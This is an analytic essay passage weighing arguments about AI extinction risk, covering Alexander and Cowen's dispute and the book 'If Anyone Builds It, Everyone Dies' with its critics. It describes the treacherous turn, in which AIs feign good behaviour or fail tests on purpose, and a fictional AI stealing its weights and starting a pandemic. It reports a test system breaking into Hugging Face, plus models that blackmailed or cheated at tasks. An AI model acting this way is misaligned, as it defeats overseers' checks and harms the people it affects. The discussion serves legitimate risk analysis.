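To get a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Alexander offers two for AI. The first is major inventions. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. The second is early human species that gave rise to a more intelligent successor. This has happened about a dozen times, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100%. Contributors to LessWrong call arguing over rival reference classes "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

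Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, makes the two figures less extreme. If something has happened k times in n cases, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (k + 1)/(n + 2). That gives about 1% for the inventions and 93% for the species.

Both reference classes have obvious defects. Any species that can count its inventions has survived all of them, so its count of fatal inventions will always be zero. The class of successor species is worse, because *Homo habilis* didn't build *Homo erectus*, and a population that gradually turns into a new species has not been killed by it. Alexander used this class to show how easily someone can produce a rival base rate, and he didn't defend the figure of 100%.

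Someone could reasonably think the inventions are much the better comparison and still not get a reassuring answer. If they give the inventions 95% of the weight and the species only 5%, the combined estimate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 93% ≈ 5.6%

Most of that comes from the comparison they think is probably wrong. To get back to 1%, they would have to dismiss that comparison almost completely, which would take an argument about what AI is like. Alexander complained that Cowen hadn't given one.

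The writer Richard Hanania has since offered a variation on the comparison with past inventions. He argues that the risks of groundbreaking technologies usually become apparent quickly, as when people died as soon as cars, aeroplanes and railways came into use. That is true of accidents, but one of Cowen's own examples counts against it as a general rule. People burned coal on a large scale for well over a century before many of them worried about its effect on the climate.

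### One scenario out of a hundred

In Alexander's second reconstruction, there are a great many possible futures, perhaps a hundred, and human extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. He uses the starship as an example again. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium or convert everyone to their religion, or they might be long dead. With dozens more such possibilities, "the aliens kill all humans" is one of a hundred, and someone who imagined even more could lower its probability below half a percent.

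The trick depends on treating the entries as equally likely, but Alexander points out that some are much more specific than others. "The aliens want to study us" covers a huge range of events, while a story in which the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years covers very few.

Philosophers call the rule behind the trick the principle of indifference: with no reason to favour one possibility over another, give them all the same probability. Its result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities:

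| How the future is divided | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives, or it doesn't | 1/2 |
| Ninety-nine ways of surviving, one of dying out | 1/100 |
| Fifty ways of surviving, fifty of dying out | 1/2 |
| One way of surviving, ninety-nine of dying out | 99/100 |

All four rows describe the same futures. They differ only in how finely the person making the list has divided survival and death, and ignorance gives no one a reason to choose one list over another.

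Alexander runs into the same problem at the end of his post. He writes that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. But if every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plonkish or trimble, someone totally uncertain about all three would have to give each 50%, for an impossible total of 150%. If they say one third instead, they have used information about how many alternatives there are. A figure of 50% for extinction comes from the first row of the table, and there is no more reason to use that row than any other.

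Alexander was arguing that anyone with a low estimate of the risk from AI must be relying on something other than uncertainty, and should say what it is. Most of that argument still holds, and he wasn't proposing 50% as the risk. Someone who estimates 33% should also say what besides uncertainty supports that number. A person who really has no information might do better to refuse to give a number. This agnosticism is coherent, but a person who holds it can't call extinction "distant" either, since that word implies a low probability.

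Extinction may not be unlikely even if every specific scenario is, because many different paths can lead to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, thinks about extinction this way in *AI #161 Part 2*, where he describes the risk as AI killing everyone "via various paths". On this view, most paths end badly once machines smarter than people are in control.

Cowen could answer that "most paths end badly" is itself a long-range forecast of the kind nobody is good at. Grace's doubts that AI goals would be so far from human ones also apply here. But this is an argument about what share of the paths is deadly, and the remoteness of each individual path doesn't help settle it.

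### No evidence

Alexander's third reconstruction is a rule that people should treat a scenario as having no chance of happening until someone proves it. He compares it to the first weeks of Covid, when doctors found no studies on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public that there was no evidence it could. Nobody had evidence that it couldn't, either, and the virus was spreading between people the whole time.

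Sometimes a lack of evidence does justify a low estimate. If nobody has evidence that a particular drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most drugs don't. The low estimate comes from that known base rate, and the lack of evidence only means there is no reason to change it. For AI, the base rate depends on the choice between reference classes.

Cowen's essay doesn't state such a rule, but he has come close to one elsewhere. In the description he posted of *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to guard against something "far from certain". Asking for a better case before giving governments new powers is reasonable, because those powers have downsides too. But this is a rule about when to act, and someone who applies it to beliefs will end up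 confident that every poorly understood danger is imaginary.

### Doubt about the size of a risk

Doubt about a probability doesn't make the probability small. Many people who find Cowen persuasive nevertheless say that it makes no sense to worry about the risk, because nobody knows how big it is and it might well be tiny.

Take someone who thinks the chance of extinction could be anywhere between 0.1% and 50% and has no idea even of its order of magnitude. One way to represent this is a log-uniform distribution, in which the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The median, which the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

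√(0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2%

The mean is

(0.5 − 0.001) / ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 8%

A decision about a single event should depend on the mean estimate of its probability. If one adviser puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0%, another puts it at 60%, and both seem equally reliable, the sensible estimate is 30%, and people should pack accordingly. In the log-uniform case, the risk has only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 10%, but values above 10% account for four-fifths of the mean.

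Lowering the bottom of the range affects the mean much less than the median. If the person decides that the risk could be as low as one in a million, the median drops to 0.07%, about a thirtieth of what it was, but the mean only falls to 3.8%. The top of the range matters more to the mean, which is about 1.3% with limits of 0.1% and 5%. So a person who wants a small estimate has to be fairly sure that the risk isn't large, which requires knowing something about AI.

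These figures don't measure the real risk, since the limits are invented. Doubt about one's own reasoning should also weaken confident forecasts of extinction, not only confident forecasts of survival. Someone who is 99% sure of extinction, but admits a one-in-three chance that their whole way of reasoning is mistaken and that the risk is really 5%, should come down to about 68%.

### Hume and long arguments

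Cowen's argument has a more respectable philosophical precedent than Alexander's three reconstructions of it suggest. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that people learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by reasoning alone. A person who had never seen fire could not deduce from its light and warmth that it would burn them. On this view, people can't predict the consequences of superhuman AI by reasoning alone, and nobody has experience of it to learn from.

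Some current critics make the same complaint without mentioning Hume. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay from early 2026, objects that many predictions that human-level AI will arrive very early rest on stories and improvised models instead of evidence.

Hume's empiricism is a good reason to prefer experiments to speculation and to hold any view of superhuman AI less firmly. It can't support the claim that things will go well, because people who have no experience of superhuman AI have no experience of it being harmless. Waiting for experience to settle the extinction claim also has a practical problem, which is that nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. People could learn that fire burns by getting burned because most of them lived.

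In an essay on commerce, Hume warned people who are making plans against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together". Cowen makes the same point as a joke about a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" from an eleven-year-old blog post. The arithmetic is on their side. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all nine are right is

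0.9^9 ≈ 39%

If each step is 70% likely, the conclusion is 4% likely. A person who finds every step convincing can easily forget to multiply the probabilities and feel almost as sure of the conclusion as of each step.

But the product is the chance that the argument works, and extinction could also happen in a way the argument doesn't mention. The number of links in an argument also depends on who lists them. Cowen's case for going ahead has at least four of its own: the old stability will end anyway, no useful international agreement is possible, an American lead makes the outcome better, and the benefits of AI will outweigh the harms. At 80% each, the chance that all four hold is about 41%.

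Alexander now says that his case is short. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), he writes that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He says his argument requires "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". That may be enough to establish that superhuman AI is coming, but extinction also requires that the AI has goals that are bad for people and that people fail to stop it. The argument therefore has fewer than nine steps, but Alexander doesn't list the weakest ones.

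### Whether to board the plane

Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow from his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, nobody can know that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", as he expects. A consistent radical agnostic would have no opinion on whether to go ahead with AI. Bostrom's old objection to people who call the future unknowable but still want to steer it applies equally to people who want to accelerate.

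Cowen's essay relies mainly on the claim that stasis has ended, which is a forecast and may be right. Even if superhuman AI is coming eventually, people can still ask for it to be safer or to arrive later. Cowen addresses this option only where he says that no agreement with China is possible. That is a judgement about diplomacy in 2023, and it doesn't depend on how hard a new technology is to predict.

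*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether someone who dismisses the risk in this way believes it is negligible or thinks people should ignore it even though it isn't. "Distant possibility" could mean either. Alexander made much the same complaint, that the phrase might stand for 1% or 33% and that Cowen never picked a number. If the risk is one in a billion, going ahead is easy to defend. At 5%, Cowen would need to explain why the benefits are worth it. He might be able to, but radical agnosticism would not be part of the explanation.

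The mathematician Timothy Gowers is similarly uncertain but takes the opposite attitude. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by just a tenth of a percentage point, they would save over eight million lives on average. This requires some confidence that their work would lower the probability and not raise it, but studying the risk is still a more natural response to not knowing than ceasing to ask about it.

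### What they have said since

Alexander's own estimate has moved. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he puts his p(doom) at 20%. This is his estimate of the chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate them. If companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%. He adds a 30% chance that, if humanity does survive, something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. On the broad definition of existential risk his total is therefore about 44%:

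0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Alexander admits that these numbers are rough. Most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, most other AI experts and ordinary people are less so, and he doesn't know enough to say who is right. He concedes that he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. Cowen could fairly ask what the figure adds to "I don't know", but it at least lets other people see what Alexander believes and work out what he should do about it.

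The two disagreed again over an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI system that was taking a test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, took what it was looking for and returned to the test. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander read Cowen as arguing that the limited damage was reassuring. He compared this to a patient with early cancer taking comfort in having only a mild cough, and to a town that stops worrying about a hurricane because its outermost cloud has brought only light rain. People know from many earlier cases that cancers grow and that hurricanes are worst near the centre, but they have no such experience of rogue AI. The comparisons therefore assume part of what Alexander needs to prove, though he can point out that AI systems have kept getting more capable. Still,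 a mild first incident is slightly better news than a severe one would have been.

In *Act like it is science* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen asks people worried about AI for a method for estimating the extra cybersecurity costs from AI break-ins two or three years ahead, an actual estimate, and a list of the shares they have bet against. That September, on the same blog, he cited figures from an AI model on how the markets had reacted. According to those figures, the big listed cybersecurity firms lost 8 to 10% of their combined value in the days after the news and had regained most of it by early September. American insurers' shares had risen 12% since the start of May, compared with about 7% for the whole market. Cowen asked whether any market price reflected a realistic chance of very bad outcomes, and said he was extremely sceptical of worries supposedly too big to show up in prices.

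Prices are a poor test of the extinction claim, though they are a good test of claims about hacking costs. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and an 80% chance that it triples the value of shares. A bet against the market would lose money if shares tripled, and nobody would be left to collect if AI killed everyone. So this investor buys shares, just like someone who expects only the boom. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia". He finds it a little embarrassing for them that nobody can tell their view apart from optimism by looking at markets. Interest rates might provide some evidence, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. But so do people who expect to be rich soon, so a rise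 in rates would be hard to interpret.

Asking for estimates a year or two ahead is consistent with Cowen's concession in 2023 that people can make short-term predictions. He made one himself in April 2026, when he warned that AI models about to be released would be too much for the older security software many companies rely on (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in came three months later. Cowen has also changed his mind about cooperation, or at least about whether to ask for it. In 2023 he saw no options for it, but after the break-in he called for a coordinated national and international effort to limit episodes of powerful models going rogue, and warned only against panic.

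Cowen's other forecasts are harder to reconcile with radical agnosticism. Fortune (2026) quotes him predicting that AI "will not bring mass unemployment", though it will change most jobs. According to a summary of a keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year, because human bottlenecks will hold it back. That is a reasoned forecast of a radical technology's medium-term effects, and it may well be right. If people and institutions keep slowing everything AI does, it will be slow to gain the power that the extinction argument requires. This is the kind of specific case for a low estimate that Alexander asked for in 2023, and critics can check it against actual growth.

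## The 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superhuman mind with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They use ignorance about AI's goals as a premise, whereas Cowen treated ignorance about AI's future as a reason to go ahead. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 1998, Yudkowsky had expected superhuman minds to find the right goals by themselves.

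### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call a prediction hard if nobody can make it reliably, such as exactly how a superhuman AI would defeat humanity. They call it easy if people can make it with confidence even though they can't work out the details. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two examples from the book's introduction.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of cases where the details are unpredictable but "we know where almost all paths lead". The first is a lottery ticket. Nobody can say which numbers a particular buyer will choose or which will come up, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. In a fair draw of six numbers from 49, a ticket has a one in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot, however the buyer picks the numbers. The second is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes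 later, but the ice will melt.

Deep Blue's win was predictable because the program was built to win. Lottery draws and melting ice don't aim at anything, and people can predict their results only because one kind of outcome vastly outnumbers the other. The book's argument needs the lottery kind of prediction to conclude that an AI's goals will be deadly, and the chess kind to conclude that the AI will achieve them.

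Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the predictions it covers, including that Stockfish will beat you at chess, that artificial minds will exceed human ones, and that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. One prediction on the list failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up about 10 kilometres above the ground, would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope. Quirk complains that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. That certainty is justified for ice, but whether it is justified for AI depends on how closely an AI's goals resemble ice.

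### From unknown goals to a known end

A chatbot runs on hundreds of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the correct output more likely. It adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process on more text. Engineers choose the data and this method, which is called gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted" because engineers don't choose the weights and can't tell by reading them what the system will do.

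Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. To explain why its wants would be hard to predict, they compare training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for surviving and reproducing and produced people who crave ice cream. No observer a million years ago could have predicted that craving, because ice cream didn't exist. MIRI's *The Problem*, which argues separately for the same conclusion, says more generally that training leads a mind to pursue "unpredictable proxies" of its target, things that accompanied success during training but may not do so later. Sweetness, for example, was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

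The inference from there to extinction has four steps:

1. Training gives a superhuman AI goals that nobody can predict or choose.
2. Very few of the goals it might end up with leave room for humans.
3. A superhuman AI gets what it wants, even if people try to stop it.
4. So everyone dies, though nobody can say which goal the AI will have or how it will kill people.

The second step doesn't assume that the AI hates anyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives examples of how people could die as a side effect. The AI might use the oxygen in the atmosphere for something else, release a great deal of waste heat, or make sure nobody builds a rival AI. People would be safe if the AI needed them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humans aren't the most efficient means to almost anything. People would therefore be safe only if the AI cared about them for their own sake.

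The book's argument relies on the unforeseeability claim, but only in its weak version, because the strong version would rule out the second step. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mature preferences to be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These two statements are consistent, just as someone can know that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing the winning numbers.

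Being unable to predict what a superhuman AI will want doesn't show that it would cause human extinction. In a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that the book compares engineers' understanding of an AI's weights to parents' understanding of their baby's genes. Parents can't predict whether their daughter will want to be a plumber or a cellist, but they can be very confident that she won't want to exterminate humanity, because billions of people have grown up before her. There is no such record for superhuman AI, so the extinction claim needs other support.

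### What makes melting ice an easy call

A physicist who says that almost all paths lead to melted ice needs a way to measure how many paths there are. Physicists treat all arrangements of the molecules' positions and speeds that have the same total energy as equally likely, and experiments confirm the resulting predictions.

The resulting odds are enormous. Melting a 10-gram ice cube takes 3,340 joules of heat. If the heat comes from a large glass of water at 60°C, the entropy of the whole, which measures how many arrangements are available to it, rises by

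3,340 / 273 − 3,340 / 333 ≈ 2.2 joules per kelvin

where 273 and 333 are the temperatures of the ice and the water on the absolute scale. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^−23, gives about 1.6 × 10^23. The arrangements in which the ice has melted therefore outnumber those in which it hasn't by a factor of e^(1.6 × 10^23), a number with more than 10^22 digits.

Goals have no such measure, so counting them has the same problem as the principle of indifference. The result depends on how finely someone divides the deadly goals and the harmless ones.

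What plays the part of the physical measure is the training process. The relevant question is how likely training is to produce each goal, which is a fact about computers and data that researchers could in principle discover. A count of goals is only a starting point:

odds of a friendly goal = (number of friendly goals / number of unfriendly goals) × (average chance of training producing a given friendly goal / the same for an unfriendly one)

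Suppose there is one friendly goal for every million unfriendly ones, but training is ten million times as likely to produce a given friendly goal as a given unfriendly one. Then the odds are ten to one in favour of a friendly AI. If training favours each friendly goal by a factor of only a thousand, the odds are a thousand to one against.

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think the odds are bad. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. The prediction isn't believable, even though a writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way. It is so specific that it won't come true unless the dominant forces steering the world are trying to bring it about. They think the same is true of good outcomes from superhuman AI.

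The whale example is a good argument against judging how likely an outcome is by counting the stories told about it, including frightening ones. But it allows an exception for outcomes that someone is deliberately trying to produce, and the dispute is about that exception. AI companies are trying to train systems that care about people, much as a determined breeder might try to produce purple whales. The example doesn't show whether the companies' methods work.

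### How much training favours friendly goals

Training can overcome bad odds of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten words, and nearly all of them are gibberish, yet chatbots write readable sentences almost every time. segyges makes a related point in *Counting arguments and AI* about phone autocorrect, which works much better than chance although it couldn't check all the options.

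The best reply is that developers can directly check what an AI writes during training, but not its goals. An AI that wants to help people, one that wants high ratings, and one that is biding its time might all write the same helpful answers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most goals that would make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role don't turn out well for people, or even leave them alive, when a much more capable AI fully pursues them. So the relevant goals are those that fit the AI's behaviour in training, and examples of good behaviour can't show which of them it has.

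MIRI concedes that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is much less random than natural selection, but expects it to find the simplest adequate solutions first. This could produce a harmful goal if "get high ratings" is simpler than "do what is good for people". But it could also favor AIs that want to help, because an AI with a different, hidden goal has to work out that it should pretend, and a helpful one doesn't. Nobody can yet measure which effect is stronger in a superhuman system.

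Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that training shapes goals far more closely than evolution did. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the question. Evolution can change only an animal's genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, and the brain has roughly 30,000 connections between cells for each letter, so most of what an adult brain contains comes from learning. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. In that respect it resembles a person's upbringing more than evolution.

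Their example is a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral. The child will very probably come to agree, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for". S.K., a LessWrong contributor who answered the essay point by point, replies that the same cultures also taught people not to have sex outside marriage. Even the lending example is imperfect, because medieval merchants who accepted the Church's ban on interest hid interest charges in currency exchanges. Evolution has also prepared the child's brain to pick up the morals of those around it, while a new AI has no such preparation beyond what training provides.

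The difference between genes and weights is still a serious objection to the evolution analogy. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try out test cases and make changes. Both points suggest that friendly goals are likelier than the ice cream example implies, though neither establishes how much likelier. The Argument's reviewer, who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky for years, notes that chatbots behave perfectly predictably on some questions and bizarrely on others. Reading the book did not resolve the reviewer's uncertainty about whether people could shape an AI's goals well enough to survive.

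That uncertainty is enough to reject the claim that extinction is an easy call. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a weaker claim, which Quirk found quite persuasive. They say that even readers who can't judge the argument should see that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". The lack of a measure over goals counts against confident optimism as much as against confident pessimism.

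### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett and his co-authors' more basic complaint is that nothing observable today would refute the theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

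The comparison depends on people already knowing that colleagues hardly ever poison an office, and that bakers don't go through millions of rounds of correction until their cookies look harmless. S.K. also points out that no existing AI could take over the world, so one that wanted to would gain nothing by trying now.

Yudkowsky and Soares do count some present behaviour as evidence. Their online supplement lists a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated at programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". If misbehaviour supports their theory, its absence has to count against it, but not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a test brings out misbehaviour in 10% of AIs with alien goals and 1% of AIs with good ones, and someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI has alien goals. Seeing misbehaviour should raise that estimate to 91%, while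 seeing good behaviour should lower it only to 48%. It can therefore be reasonable to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour, as long as the evidence from many different passed tests is allowed to add up.

Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviours on the list are human, not alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. S.K. offers GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as an alien drive, and adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, given what Germans did under the Nazis. This exchange matters more for the extinction claim than for the general claim that AI is dangerous. A superhuman AI with the drives of a human tyrant could be a catastrophe without causing extinction, because tyrants usually want people to rule.

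The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to the other side. People who expect training to produce lasting good goals and people who expect it to produce only a convincing imitation of them make nearly the same predictions about today's chatbots, so if the evidence so far can't refute one view, it can't refute the other. A prediction that is hard to test may still be true, but the difficulty is a good reason to hold it less firmly than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

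Parts of the theory are easier to test than the whole. Researchers can check whether trained systems pursue proxies, as the boat-racing program did. The system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get what it needed for a test is a more recent example of pursuing success by means nobody intended. Researchers can also check whether intended goals carry over to new situations better or worse as models become more capable. A long trend of improvement would be evidence against the first step of the book's argument.

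### Sceptical theism

The idea that good behaviour may hide other aims has a precedent in theology. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) drew this comparison when discussing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it fits the 2025 book just as well.

Sceptical theism is a reply to the argument that suffering is evidence against God. In an example from the philosopher William Rowe, a deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem necessary" to "probably isn't". They say that human minds are limited and that God may have reasons we can't understand.

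Bostrom rejected a similar inference by critics, who had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed test environment and releasing it once it had behaved well for long enough. He answered that an unfriendly AI that was intelligent enough would realise that behaving well would get it released. It might even fail some tests deliberately so that its makers underestimated it. He called the point at which it stops pretending the "treacherous turn".

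Danaher warns that this kind of scepticism is hard to contain. Critics of sceptical theism imagine a believer who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If any suffering might serve some unknown good, the believer can't tell whether to help. Similarly, if an AI might be hiding its abilities, for all anyone knew in 2015, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson was already superhuman and waiting for its chance. Danaher sees two ways to respond and doesn't choose between them. People could find this conclusion absurd, revise the idea of the treacherous turn and go on trusting careful tests. Or they could accept it, but then they should be more worried than Bostrom and shut down AI research altogether.

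There is a good deal of room between those responses. An AI can't deceive its testers before it has the ability to do so, and nobody had reason to think that Watson had it. For more capable systems, the value of a test depends on how well the AI can pretend. Suppose a tester thinks good and bad goals equally likely. An AI with good goals passes every test, and one with bad goals gives itself away in 1% of them, independently each time. After 500 passes the chance of bad goals has dropped from 50% to 0.7%. But if one in ten AIs with bad goals is a perfect deceiver, no number of passes can bring the chance below

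0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

Observation can therefore reassure people, but how much depends on how likely perfect deception is. S.K. notes that the most advanced models are probably aware when people are testing them. That awareness may not change how they behave, but testers can't assume it doesn't.

### A test that comes only once

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to discount an AI's good behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the AI deceiving anyone. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone and can't stop people from changing its goals. After that point it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work the first time after it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't test in exactly the conditions it will meet and can't bring back for repairs.

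Barnett and colleagues doubt the book's sharp line between before and after. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them. That is how cars and planes became safer, and how OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Kraus also finds that the book never makes clear why the break would be so clean.

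*A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a commenter who replies that slow progress makes no difference, because lessons from failures that people can learn from must still hold once AI reaches the point where a failure "kills the observer".

Gradual progress makes some difference. If the first AI able to take over is only slightly more capable than the one before, most of what engineers learned from its predecessor will probably still apply. But an AI that can't win has no reason to fight, whatever its goals are, and even a small gain in ability could suddenly give it one. Until then, its makers would have seen only how AIs behave without such a reason.

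An AI with deadly goals that expects its makers to replace it next year can't wait until victory is certain. Some such AIs should gamble on a 10% chance of success, and most of those attempts would fail where people could see them. If the book is right about AIs' goals, it would be surprising for AI to become very powerful without any such attempts. People can check this prediction before the decisive test, though it doesn't cover an AI patient enough to leave the attempt to its successors.

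### The three questions in the Lawfare review

Kraus thinks the risk of extinction depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

Kraus's main reason for hope about alignment is that AI systems could do much of the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Their second point is stronger. AI has made rapid progress in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof line by line, and no such checker exists for a claim that a superhuman AI will stay friendly. Even so, Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems capable enough to produce useful ideas and safe enough to work with.

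The third step of the book's argument is that a misaligned AI would win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a very easy call that a superhuman AI could defeat humanity, and compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The reviewer for *The Argument* agrees and draws a comparison with small children, who try to deceive one parent about what the other said without realising that the parents can text each other.

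Kraus answers that intelligence isn't the same as power. AI companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI systems could watch the expensive ones for signs of malice. There may also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other, since nobody will have aligned them either. The book's comparison to the Aztecs facing guns partly supports Kraus. The Aztec defeat also required smallpox and many thousands of soldiers from rival peoples, and with few allies the better-armed Spanish might have lost. But the example also shows how a small force can turn a much larger population against itself.

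The Argument's reviewer identifies a more basic assumption, that nobody can build a superhuman AI that only answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. MIRI defends this by arguing that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. An AI that has to get a ball up a hill whatever happens will treat people in its way as it treats a wall. This is plausible for an AI that runs projects, but less obviously true of one that explains how a disease works. But companies want AI employees as well as AI reference books, so somebody will probably try to build the more dangerous kind.

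Kraus's last question is about the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic, makes itself far more intelligent and covers the Earth with power plants. When its training ends, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible once AI reaches Sable's level. But better testing wouldn't guarantee that anyone acted on the results, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity responds well to shocks.

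### The demand for details

Quirk regrets the Sable story for a different reason. It makes a series of predictions that are hard to get right, and readers who find fault with one may think they have refuted the whole book. But critics also object when there is no story. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalls an AI investor's complaint that people who predict doom never describe convincingly how it will happen.

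Nielsen, the physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange with Vinge, thinks this demand creates a dilemma. If people can describe a path to extinction in detail, then by definition finding that path doesn't take superhuman intelligence. If they can't, the danger sounds vague and sceptics dismiss it. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that sceptics understandably want detailed, plausible scenarios, but that people should expect not to foresee what a superintelligence could do, because it will see possibilities that they don't.

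Nielsen describes two further obstacles to good arguments on either side. A convincing recipe for killing everyone would be dangerous to publish, so people who worry about extinction have good reason to stay vague. And a strong enough argument that extinction is coming would probably lead people to prevent it. He suspects that these obstacles are why so many people end up believing what their friends believe.

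The dilemma is a good reason not to hold missing details against the extinction claim. But it doesn't support the claim, because people whose fears were unfounded would be equally unable to supply details. Stories are also more useful than the dilemma suggests. If a human author can find one route that would work, a superhuman AI has at least that one. People can then block that route, as Kraus proposes to do with several of Sable's, but they can't learn from the story how many others remain.

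Nielsen avoids this problem by first setting AI aside and asking whether there is a cheap and simple recipe that would let a small group destroy the world. This is a question about physics and technology, so people can take it seriously without guessing what a superhuman mind would think of. In a somewhat similar case about 2.4 billion years ago, microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the other life on Earth. If such recipes exist, the next question is whether an AI could find one. Nielsen's intuition is that they do and that it could, though he admits that thoughtful people's intuitions differ a great deal.

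This version of the danger does not depend on AI having unpredictable goals. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that would kill nearly everyone. An AI that did exactly what its users told it to would have suited the cult's purpose.

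## Probabilities of extinction and the forecasting record

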